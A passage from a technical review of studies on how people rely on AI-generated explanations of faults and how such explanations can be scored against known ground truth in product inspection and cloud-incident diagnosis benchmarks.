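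Sources alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but opened none. Careful people may open sources more often, so this doesn't prove that opening them caused the difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and documents retrieved in a plant may not be.

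Participants did notice some contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil and then gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with the inconsistent explanations 69.7 percent of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3 percent of the time. Three questions are too few to establish the size of the effect, but 69.7 percent is still high for explanations that contradict themselves. Training can also remove contradictions, which may be one of the few warnings readers notice. Yao and colleagues, for instance, filtered out training texts whose reasoning did not match the final answer. A model trained on the remaining texts may give wrong explanations that are more consistent and so harder to catch.

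### Trust carries over from one case to the next

An inspector reads each explanation after having read many others. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) studied repeated use of an AI assistant by lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the assistant's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their mind. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

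In the important cases, where the doctor and the assistant first disagreed, doctors switched to 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. These percentages are rough because each experimental condition had only 20 doctors.

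Srinivasan and Thomason then added short explanations supporting whatever the assistant had answered, right or wrong. Showing them only when trust was at 4 or below reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13 to 31 percent. When doctors saw them every time, their decisions became less accurate. When trust was high (above 8), the researchers instead showed one or two reasons why the assistant might be wrong, which reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 percent. This worked less well when people saw such reasons on every problem, perhaps because they stopped reading them closely. In the science task, making people wait ten seconds before their final decision also helped when trust was high.

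This would be hard to copy in a plant. Participants learned the correct answer within seconds, whereas plant staff may not learn a fault's cause until weeks later, if ever. Participants also reported their trust after every problem, and estimates based on their behaviour were not accurate enough to replace these reports. An inspector's trust could therefore drift for a long time before anyone noticed.

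### Evidence that the reader can open

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that explanations cause overreliance. In the study, 208 non-experts assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw the verdict, a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third read a sentence restating the verdict and percentage. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

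When the verdict was wrong, people used it 39.5 percent of the time with the first kind of explanation, 32.1 percent with the second and 35.5 percent with neither. These differences could be due to chance. All three groups used correct verdicts far more often, between 71 and 76 percent of the time, so they were telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

These explanations may differ from a free summary because they quoted particular passages and described how each one bore on the verdict, so a reader could open the document and compare. A reader can check a free summary only against general knowledge. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Participants could also open a document with one click, without leaving the page. Nearly two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none, whereas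 the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment went unused. Warren and colleagues add that fact-checking may have felt more serious than answering trivia.

Still, the two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the fact-checking study, explaining the verdict raised the use of wrong advice by 4.0 points over no explanation. In the trivia study, an explanation without sources raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points. With about 70 people per group, Warren and colleagues could not have distinguished an effect that small from zero. Their participants could also decline a verdict by asking for more research, while Theta's users had to commit to an answer, which probably explains some of the large difference in overall acceptance. The result makes a large increase in overreliance unlikely when the evidence is one click away, but a small one remains possible. The explanations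 also replaced some reading. Without them, 83 percent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had them.

Reading the evidence behind an explanation does not protect against error when the evidence itself is misleading. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer and sources. The assistant raised their average accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

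The physicians also judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. In cases where the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random. The questions with supportive sources may have been harder, or physicians who already doubted themselves may have read the sources more generously. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people treat support as correctness. If a model mistakes a cut in a cable for a scratch, a repair manual's page on scratches can still support what the model writes about scratches, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

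The kind of evidence the reader can open therefore matters, because a photograph of the actual cable can show that "upper right" is wrong, while a general procedure can't.

### When the image is right there

An inspector with the part in hand has the best evidence for checking an explanation's claims about what is visible, so a false explanation might do little harm. The closest test of this is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. The participants had trained in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each image came with an AI system's suggested finding, which was correct 70 percent of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 images, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Three experienced radiologists had rated how correct each explanation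 was, separately from whether the suggested finding was right.

Written explanations led to significant overreliance, although everyone could see the X-ray. Adding the heat map to the text reduced overreliance, and this combination was the most useful of the four displays. An explanation full of errors hurt participants' decisions when the system's suggestion was right, but could help reveal the mistake when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions were dangerous when the explanation was largely accurate. In one example, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly, and participants tended to agree with the system.

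Fault explanations can easily mix true details with a false one in this way, and the true details make the false one more believable. Suppose a model writes "a straight mark at the lower left, consistent with a scratch" about the cable with the cut. The inspector looks at the lower left, finds a straight mark, and may accept "scratch" because the rest was correct.

Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong rating from an AI system. The wrong ratings cut the share of correct answers from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the harm but did not prevent it. The wrong ratings came without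 explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a persuasive explanation would have misled the radiologists more.

The evidence from factories is more encouraging but narrower. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers inspected images of real products with help from an AI system. According to the figures read by participants in Truss and colleagues' study, adding heat maps raised the inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on defective and on faultless products) from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. The share of defects they found rose from 82.0 to 93.0 percent, and they worked just as fast. But a heat map only marks a location, which a worker can check by looking. It doesn't name the defect or give a cause, so it can't be wrong about either.

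None of these experiments gave factory inspectors, maintenance technicians or engineers a deliberately wrong written explanation of a fault. The evidence on false text comes from studies of lay people and doctors. Inspectors' close knowledge of their products should help them, but many work under time pressure, which probably doesn't help.

### When the reader cannot see the image

Some readers have only the text, such as an engineer who gets a report about a turbine blade hundreds of kilometres away. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, designed two scores for such readers, especially blind and low-vision users. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and neither requires knowing the correct answer.

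"Visual fidelity" is the share of an explanation's visual details that a second look at the image confirms. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, phrased so that "yes" confirms a detail. A multimodal model then answers them from the image:

$$\text{visual fidelity}=\frac{\text{questions answered yes}}{\text{all questions}}$$

"Contrastiveness" measures whether the explanation favours the given answer over the alternatives. A program first masks every mention of the possible answers, so that the explanation can't score well just by repeating its conclusion. Another model then estimates the probability that the masked text *E* implies each possible answer. With *a*₀ for the answer the model gave and *a*ⱼ for each option, including that one:

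$$\text{contrastiveness}=\frac{P(E \text{ implies } a_0)}{\sum_j P(E \text{ implies } a_j)}$$

In the paper's example, a model labels an afternoon photograph as taken at noon. Its explanation cites a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. Only half of the details pass the check, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The masked text implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72, since a clock and some shadows fit either. That gives a contrastiveness of 0.57. The explanation omits the time on the clock, which would have shown which answer was right. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is a reason to doubt the explanation even though it reads well.

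He and colleagues then tested whether the scores help people. Online participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each version of the display had 30 participants and 300 judgements per dataset. On everyday photographs, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone. The share of wrong answers that people believed fell by 15.4 points, and they also rejected fewer correct answers. Showing either score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only about 2 to 4 points. Another group saw random numbers instead of the scores and did worse than the groups that saw real ones, so the benefit did not come merely from seeing a number. These results exclude "unsure" responses.

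People responded about the same way whether the display called a number visual fidelity, contrastiveness or just "AI confidence", so readers will probably follow a bad score as readily as a good one. When people saw different scores under the same label, they made better decisions with scores that more closely tracked the model's actual accuracy. A list of confirmed and unconfirmed details worked at least as well as the visual fidelity number, but contrastiveness was less helpful when described in words than when shown as a number.

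The scores separate right answers from wrong ones better on some images than on others. Across three models, the product of the scores averaged 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on everyday photographs, but only 0.06 higher on photographs that blind people had taken with their phones. The researchers attribute much of that weakness to a strict answer key that marked valid answers as wrong. The scores' definitions also limit their use for faults. Contrastiveness needs a list of alternatives. A product's defect list could serve, but the score can't favour a fault missing from it. Visual fidelity applies only to what a camera can show, so an explanation could score 1.0 for describing a cut accurately and still blame the wrong machine for it.

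### What to put on the screen

The best-supported choice is to show the image beside the text, with the suspected location marked. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study did best with text and a heat map together, and heat maps alone helped the factory workers. If the mark and the text come from separate components, they will sometimes disagree, and the display should show the disagreement. Automatically rewriting the text to match the mark would remove a warning that readers can use.

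Documents should appear in the same window, open at the passage the explanation relies on. The heading should also identify the passage's subject (which unit, which date, which kind of fault), because the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study went wrong when a source seemed to fit. It makes sense to separate what the image shows from what the model infers, because true details can make a false conclusion more believable. The cause should have its own heading and a note that the photograph cannot confirm it. No experiment here tested that layout.

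Showing two candidate faults instead of one may help an inspector who has no idea what the fault is, but it is a weak defence against a mistaken model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent with lay participants. On the questions where the AI model was least confident, they showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers. Where the model was wrong, accuracy improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

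It seems best to show reasons for doubt and add short pauses sparingly, for instance on decisions that are expensive to reverse, because both become less effective when they are routine. A quality score or an automatic flag on doubtful explanations should appear only after someone has checked it against known faults from the same plant.

Whatever the design, a pilot should measure inspectors' decisions as well as asking them how they feel. An evaluator can take parts with known faults, pair some with correct explanations and others with plausible wrong ones, and record what inspectors do with each. The evaluator should count how often inspectors accept wrong explanations and how often they reject correct ones, because an interface that taught them to reject every explanation would eliminate overreliance but give the plant no benefit from the explanations.

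## Establishing the true fault, and how often explanations match it

Few sources of ground truth are enough to check all five claims an explanation can make. Marked photographs don't record a fault's cause, so many tests never check the causal part of an explanation.

### What each kind of record can settle

| Record | Is there a fault? | Type | Location | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
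| Photograph with a defect label and a marked region | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fault that someone injected on purpose | Yes, after a check that it took effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: undoing the change should work, but other repairs need a test |
| Code fix | Yes, if the failure stops | Usually | Yes, in the changed lines | Usually, if the failure returns without the fix | Yes, one that works |
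| Teardown or repair record | Yes | Yes, if the technician wrote it down | Yes, down to the part | Sometimes | Yes, if the fault stayed away |
| Incident report | Yes | Usually | Usually | The investigators' conclusion | What they did, which may not be the best option |

MVTec AD, MVTec LOCO AD and VisA are widely used collections of labelled product photographs. Each defective image comes with a mask that marks the defect's pixels. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 73 defect types in MVTec AD and 67 in VisA. MVTec LOCO AD adds faults of arrangement, such as an intact part in the wrong place. Masks work less well for missing parts, which have no pixels, so annotators need a rule for what to mark.

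Masks and labels don't identify a defect's cause, and benchmarks handle this differently. MMAD's "defect analysis" questions ask how the defect may affect the product, not what caused it. *ADClaw* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions another benchmark, VisA-D&R, that asks for possible causes, but one defect can have several. For *LDU-Bench* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed cause labels for 532 microscope images of computer chips. These labels are inferred from images, so they are weaker evidence than a record of what the machine did.

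Someone who injects a fault knows its cause, whether the fault is in a cable, a simulated chemical plant or a computer network. But an injection can fail. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, broke parts of working cloud applications and then checked that each fault had its intended effect. Closing one machine to new programs, for example, changes nothing if the system can start them on another. They rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because the symptoms were unstable or could not support a diagnosis. Engineers also tend to inject the faults they think of, usually one at a time, whereas real faults can overlap.

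A repair is good evidence of the cause if a single change made the fault disappear. If a technician replaced a bearing, a belt and a sensor in one visit, the record doesn't show which of them was faulty. A restart can clear a failure without removing its cause. Even a careful record may show that a bearing was worn but not why.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) uses incident reports to test diagnoses, but the reports' conclusions may be mistaken. According to *SHELDON* (2026), the answer key of the ORCA-Bench benchmark can also include faults that began after someone had reported the incident. Because a model has to name every listed cause, it would fail if it correctly left out such a fault.

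### Choosing the test cases

A model may have seen public test images and their labels during training, such as those in MVTec AD, which dates from 2019. The safest test images are a plant's own, taken after the model's training ended and never published.

In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?*, Khvatskii, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two models on 95 new photographs from workshops and training centres and 58 from the internet that the models might have seen before. An expert judged whether each weld was acceptable for three uses: recreational vehicles and boats, aircraft, and farming. GPT-4o and a smaller open model, LLaVA-1.6, described each weld and then gave their own verdicts.

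Both models scored higher on the internet images. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.675 there and 0.536 on the workshop images. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the welds accepted by the model that the expert also accepted, with recall *R*, the share of the expert's acceptable welds that the model accepted:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Khvatskii and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorized training data. But 53 percent of the expert's judgements in the internet set were "acceptable", compared with 28 percent in the workshop set, which makes a high F1 easier to get on the internet set. A program that accepted every weld would get an F1 of 0.69 on the internet images, slightly higher than GPT-4o's, and 0.44 on the workshop images. The study also measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model rates a random acceptable weld above a random unacceptable one. By this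 measure, which doesn't depend on the share of acceptable welds, GPT-4o did only 3.5 to 5.2 points better on internet images than on workshop images. Memorization may explain some of that gap, but so may differences in lighting and camera angle.

The study is more informative as an early measurement of verdicts. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o accepted 47 of the workshop welds for farming, 29 of which the expert had rejected. It accepted eight for aircraft, three of which the expert had rejected. The models and the expert also gave reasons, but the scores cover only the verdicts, and a comparison of the reasons found nothing significant.

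A test set also needs normal items. If 95 of 100 test images show a defect, a model that always reports a defect is 95 percent accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent. Some of the normal items should be the detector's false alarms. In a pipeline that calls the language model only after an alarm, these are the only normal items the model will get, and they probably look more like defects than a typical good part does. Tests on software incidents also need to let the model answer that nothing is wrong. The prompt in *SHELDON* tells the model that there may be no root cause and asks it to determine first whether an incident occurred.

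Finally, two people should label each fault without seeing each other's answers. When Ji and colleagues had 100 chip images labelled a second time, the new label for the defect type matched the original in 79 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance. With observed agreement *p*ₒ and chance agreement *p*ₑ,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The labellers' kappa was 0.727, which implies that chance would produce about 23 percent agreement. Most disagreements were between similar-looking types, such as "bump protrusion" and "buried anomaly". A model that matches 79 percent of these labels may therefore be about as good as a second labeller, and a score far above that would be hard to interpret.

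For Cloud-OpsBench, two practitioners independently reviewed each answer and the evidence needed to confirm it, and a third settled their disagreements. This review changed 9.4 percent of the annotations, even though the team had injected the faults itself.

### Results from inspection

MMAD contains 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images from the three collections above and a fourth, GoodsAD. GPT-4V wrote the questions and answers from images with the defect highlighted and a prompt that included the defect's label. Then 26 people spent over 200 working hours filtering out the bad questions, or about 18 seconds per surviving question if the total was 200 hours. The answers about type and location therefore rest on human annotations, while those about appearance and effect are mostly text that GPT-4V wrote and people checked.

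The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures for people and GPT-4o come from Jiang and colleagues, and the others from Wu and colleagues.

| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | ADClaw | Ordinary people | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 68.6 | 64.1 | 75.0 | 86.9 | 95.2 |
| What type is it? | 65.8 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 66.3 | 75.0 |
| Where is it? | 55.6 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
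| What does it look like? | 73.2 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 71.3 | 83.3 |
| How might it affect the product? | 83.4 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 94.2 |
| Average, including two kinds of question about the product | 74.9 | 77.7 | 82.1 | 78.7 | 86.7 |

The human figures are rough, because they come from three researchers and five other people answering a sample of 177 questions. ADClaw, an agent built on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, writes code to measure a suspicious part and compare it with normal examples. Its average is within five points of the experts', but that includes questions models answer well, such as what the product is. It is 20 points behind the experts on whether there is a defect at all. *InspectorGPT* (2026) has a slightly higher average, 82.4 percent, and a similar weakness, scoring 73.9 percent on whether there is a defect.

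Published MMAD scores lag behind model releases. A November 2026 comparison by Wu and colleagues still uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) includes the newer Gemini 3, which averaged 89.3 percent on questions about MVTec AD images and 82.3 percent on those about VisA images. These averages cover five kinds of question instead of seven and leave out MMAD's other two image collections, so they aren't directly comparable with the experts' 86.7 percent. They suggest, though, that general-purpose models have closed much of the gap with experts.

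*RobustMAD* (2026) argues that multiple-choice questions don't reflect the open-ended ones that come up in real inspection. The format also makes the task easier. A model can pick "cut" from a list and still write "scratch" when it has to name the defect itself. A question about the type of defect also reveals that there is one.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how separate finding a defect is from identifying its type or describing its appearance. They gave an older model, InternVL2-40B, the true location and size of each defect in words. Its accuracy rose by 25 points at detecting defects and 28 at locating them, but by only 1.4 at identifying their type, and it did not improve at describing their appearance. When they instead gave it the output of a real detector, PatchCore, its accuracy at detecting defects fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on how they drew the output on the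 image. PatchCore produces a heat map for normal images too, which encourages false alarms. Anyone who adds a detector's heat map to a prompt should therefore test the model with and without it.

LDU-Bench comes closer to scoring a whole explanation, because it tests the verdict, type, location and cause separately. The best overall model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.932 for the verdict, 0.201 for the type, 0.492 for the location and 0.409 for the cause. Each score is out of 1, but they are calculated differently. The verdict and type scores are F1 scores averaged over the categories, so rare types count as much as common ones. The location score combines the overlap between the model's box and the true region with the share of that region the box covers. A box around the whole image covers the whole defect but scores only 0.066. The cause score gives half credit for a related answer.

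The score for type is low partly because the prompt didn't define the defect labels. Adding short definitions raised GPT-5.4's F1 on pairs of easily confused defects from 0.480 to 0.604. Ji and colleagues point out that chip factories define their labels differently, so a model has to be given each plant's definitions. A plant can fix this part of the problem by including them in the prompt.

The results for causes are more worrying. People graded 250 of the models' explanations of causes and found invented details in only 1.2 percent, yet the best model scored only 0.216 for the cause on the same images. The explanations mostly described things visible in the image but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

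### Results from diagnosing software failures

Cloud software is a good place to test causal claims because engineers can inject a fault and record what the system does afterwards. But the cause can be hard to identify because failures spread. A broken database can produce errors in a dozen services that depend on it, and the service with the most errors may have no fault of its own.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tried to isolate the model's reasoning from the rest of a diagnosis system. They used 300 recorded faults from two applications, MicroSS and Online Boutique, and extracted the alerts in advance. Six open-weight models then worked from the alerts and a map of how the components depend on each other. Some runs gave the model everything at once, and others let it investigate step by step with simple tools. Each model had to give three ranked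 hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a fault type, the path by which the fault spread, and a written justification. The study had 48,000 runs.

The main measure is accuracy within the first *k* hypotheses:

$$A@k=\frac{\text{faults whose true answer is among the first } k \text{ hypotheses}}{\text{all faults}}$$

The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, identified both the right component and the right fault type in its first hypothesis for at most 31 percent of the MicroSS faults, compared with 2 percent for guessing. On Online Boutique, which has more components and fault types, its best result was 3.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Allowing three hypotheses raised the model's results only to 36 and 8.8 percent.

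The path score only checks that the path exists on the map of components, not that the fault took it. When Llama 3.3 planned its investigation in advance, it gave a possible path in its first hypothesis for 72 percent of MicroSS faults, but it named the right component and fault type for only 23 percent. Many of its explanations therefore gave a possible path but got the component or fault type wrong.

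Riddell and colleagues also sorted the models' reasoning errors into 16 types:

| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming a causal link without support; relying on evidence too weak for the claim; settling on one hypothesis too early; using a logical fallacy; contradicting itself |
| Diagnosis | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that reported the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
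| Procedure | Keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts; treating imagined tool output as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; miscalculating |

GPT-5 labelled these errors in 3,073 runs, and two of the researchers checked 30 of them, with a kappa of 0.92. The average run contained about five types of error. Four types were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: settling too early, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a contradicted claim. The share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when one of these was present. This is a correlation, and hard cases may cause both the errors and the wrong answers. Two other errors, blaming the component that reported the symptom and relying on weak evidence, were associated with more correct answers. This is probably because models had to give three hypotheses, so an error in the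 third could accompany a correct first one.

Cloud-OpsBench has the most detailed ground truth of these tests. Wang and colleagues injected 754 faults of 57 types into Online Boutique, a shop made of 11 small services, and TrainTicket, a booking system with 41. They saved the output of 12 diagnostic tools for each fault so every model could investigate the same incident. A model starts with a description of the symptom, chooses which tools to run, and names a component and a fault type from a list. An explanation would have to get both of these facts right, although the model doesn't write a full explanation. Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which both are correct.

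GLM-5.1 had the highest joint accuracy on Online Boutique, at 0.78, and GPT-5 had the highest on TrainTicket, at 0.68. The averages over eleven models were 0.59 and 0.49, respectively. Even Qwen3-14B reached 0.42 on Online Boutique, where the larger Qwen 3 model in the previous study scored 3.5 percent. The two studies used different faults, and the models in this one could also read configurations and source code. A diagnosis score therefore depends heavily on the evidence available to the model, and plant operators can't assume that a published figure will apply to their own sensors and records.

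Wang and colleagues also checked whether each model had seen enough to confirm its answer. In one case, a shipping service received no traffic because the system was looking for a program labelled "shipping_service", while the actual label was "shippingservice". For this type of fault, the required evidence can take the form

$$M_1 \wedge \left[\,M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)\,\right]$$

where *M*₁ is the symptom (no traffic reaches the program), *M*₂ the label the system looks for, *M*₃ the program's actual label, and *M*₄ a configuration file that shows both labels. The model saw *M*₁ and *M*₂ and correctly reported a mismatch, but it never looked up the program's actual label.

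GPT-5 gave the right answer without complete evidence in 33.1 percent of all cases on Online Boutique and 29.4 percent on TrainTicket. It was right in 68 percent of cases on each, so almost half of its correct diagnoses lacked complete evidence. It had complete evidence but gave a wrong answer in only 3.9 percent of cases on Online Boutique and 1.5 percent on TrainTicket, compared with 21.7 and 18.1 percent for the smaller Qwen3-14B.

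Some of these gaps could have been flaws in the answer key, so the researchers examined 100 runs from three models that had been scored as correct but unconfirmed. In 73, the model had stopped at a revealing error message without checking the setting behind it. In 22, the evidence fitted more than one fault and the model had guessed. Only five had confirmed the cause by a valid method that was not in the answer key.

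A correct guess still leads to the right repair, but guessing becomes a problem when different faults share a symptom. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88 percent of the faults rated easy, 89 percent of those rated medium, and none of those rated hard. The hard faults were slowdowns in which the components could look healthy and the logs contained no obvious clue.

An engineer may be able to get better-supported explanations from the same model by organizing its investigation better. GLM-5.1 gathered complete evidence in 38 percent of TrainTicket cases when it ran in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and in 81 percent when it ran inside Codex, a program for coding agents. Its joint accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.67.

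Newer models also miss causes in live or realistic systems. Artificial Analysis reported in May 2026 that the top model on *ITBench-AA*, its test of incident diagnosis, was Claude Opus 4.7, with 47 percent. In *CTBench* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.5 failed to give the exact cause of 66 out of 126 telecom faults. It had often run the right commands and found useful evidence but then blamed the wrong mechanism or device, although some failures were only formatting errors. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) found that models can fail differently on the same kind of task. Qwen mostly overlooked decisive evidence, while Claude Sonnet mostly misread it.

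GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model with a published comparison of verdicts and reasons, though the test used research plans, not equipment. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), the model had to decide whether a plan was specific enough to carry out and, if not, which decision was missing. It gave the right verdict for 67.5 percent of real plans, but only 1.5 percent of its answers combined a right verdict with full marks for the reasons. The standard was strict, since an answer failed if it lost a mark on any of three criteria. The model's objections were almost always concrete, but they tended to identify the wrong missing decision.

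## Scoring an explanation against the known fault

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters, but free text is harder to mark. One model may write "a slit in the insulation" and another "damage at the lower left", and both may refer to the same cut. The most dependable procedure is to extract the claims from the text alone, compare each with the ground truth, and score correctness and completeness separately.

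The first step uses only the text because an evaluator who already knows that the cable has a cut at the lower left may read "damage near the edge" as referring to that cut, and give credit for a location that isn't in the text.

### Extracting and checking the claims

AnomalyJev, the claim-by-claim method from Wang and colleagues, automates this procedure for product images. A small language model with 0.8 billion parameters reads the explanation and answers 15 fixed questions. One is whether the text claims a defect exists. Another is which type of defect it names, chosen from the product's own defect list plus "other", "unspecified" and "none". Nine more cover the location, one for each cell of a three-by-three grid over the image. The model never sees the image or the ground truth, and it is instructed to report what the text claims, true or not.

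The model selects each answer from a list instead of writing it. It converts the text, the question and the options into vectors and computes a score for each option *j*:

$$s_j=\frac{(W_o h_j+b_o)^{\top}(W_d h_d+b_d)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *h*ⱼ is the vector for the option and *h*_d is the vector at the end of the whole input. The model learns the matrices *W* and offsets *b* in training, and *d* is the length of the two vectors in the product, 256. The model chooses the option with the highest score. Because it generates no text, it always gives the same answers for the same explanation, and every answer comes from the list.

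Ordinary code then compares the explanation with the labels. The verdict and the defect type must match, and the location counts as right if any cell the text names overlaps the marked defect. This is lenient, since a text that named all nine cells would always be right about the location. The instructions for human raters prevent this by treating "throughout the whole object" as naming no specific location, but the formulas contain no such rule.

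### Two scores for one explanation

The scores use five quantities:

- *v* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- *K* is the number of details that the ground truth can check. For a labelled defect there are two, type and location.
- *n* is the number of those details that the explanation states.
- *w* is the number it states wrongly.
- *r* is the number it states correctly.

$$\text{correctness}=v\left[1-\beta\,\mathbf{1}[w\ge 1]-\gamma\,\frac{\max(w-1,\,0)}{\max(n-1,\,1)}\right]$$

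$$\text{completeness}=v\left[(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\frac{r}{K}\right]$$

The term **1**[*w* ≥ 1] equals 1 if the text contains at least one wrong detail, and 0 otherwise. The first wrong detail therefore deducts β, and any further ones together deduct up to γ. The details determine a share α of completeness, and the verdict determines the rest. Wang and colleagues set α and β to 0.5 and γ to 0.25. For a faultless product there are no details to check, so both scores equal *v*.

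For the cable with a cut at the lower left, the explanation "There is a scratch at the lower left" has the right verdict and location but the wrong fault type. Its correctness is 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 × 0/1 = 0.5, and its completeness is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

| Explanation | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a cut at the lower left." | 1 | 1 |
| "There is a fault." | 1 | 0.5 |
| "There is a scratch at the lower left." | 0.5 | 0.75 |
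| "There is a scratch at the upper right." | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "There is no fault." | 0 | 0 |

On correctness alone, "There is a fault" scores the same as the full and accurate explanation. It also scores higher than the third explanation, which gets the type wrong but would send an inspector to the right place. Suppose one model writes "There is a fault" for each of 100 cut cables. Another always names a type and a location, and gets both right for 60 cables, one right for 30 and neither for 10. The vague model scores higher on correctness (1.00 against 0.775) but lower on completeness (0.50 against 0.875).

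Completeness alone has the opposite weakness, because guessing doesn't lower the score. "There is a fault" and "There is a scratch at the upper right" both score 0.5, even though the scratch is invented. Only the correctness score penalizes the invented detail.

A completeness score of 0.5 also overstates how good an explanation is, because the formula gives half the available credit for the verdict alone. The human raters' instructions gave a bare "yes, there is a defect" the lowest mark on a three-point completeness scale, the same as a wrong verdict.

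The weights are a convention. Wang and colleagues tried other penalties and found that agreement with the experts did not change as long as the levels stayed in the same order. But their measure of agreement depends only on order, so this result supports scoring an explanation with one wrong detail above an explanation with two, but doesn't show that it should score exactly twice as much. Average scores depend on the weights, so they are comparable only between models scored with the same weights. Publishing the separate error rates for verdict, type and location as well is safer.

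AnomalyJev doesn't check causes, but the formulas can treat a cause as a third detail if the ground truth includes a confirmed one. Suppose a blade made the cut and the model writes "A cut at the lower left, caused by abrasion." With only type and location checked, this explanation scores 1 on both measures. With the cause included, correctness falls to 0.5 and completeness to 0.83. Nobody has tested this extension against expert ratings. It would also need a list of possible causes or a rule for matching them.

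### Which graders agree with experts

To test graders, Wang and colleagues had two experts rate 440 explanations for correctness (11 models, each explaining the same 40 images) and half of them for completeness. They compared each grader's scores with the ratings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if both put the explanations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the results for the first expert:

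| Grader | Compares the explanation with | ρ for correctness | ρ for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (shared phrases) | A reference text built from the ground truth | 0.205 | 0.124 |
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | The same | 0.314 | 0.251 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning of words) | The same | 0.245 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, one-line prompt | The image, with no ground truth | 0.524 | 0.575 |
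| Qwen3-VL-30B as judge | The true defect, marked and named | 0.864 | 0.741 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | The same | 0.967 | 0.884 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | The same | 0.967 | 0.914 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash extracts claims, fixed rule scores them | The labels | 0.942 | 0.883 |
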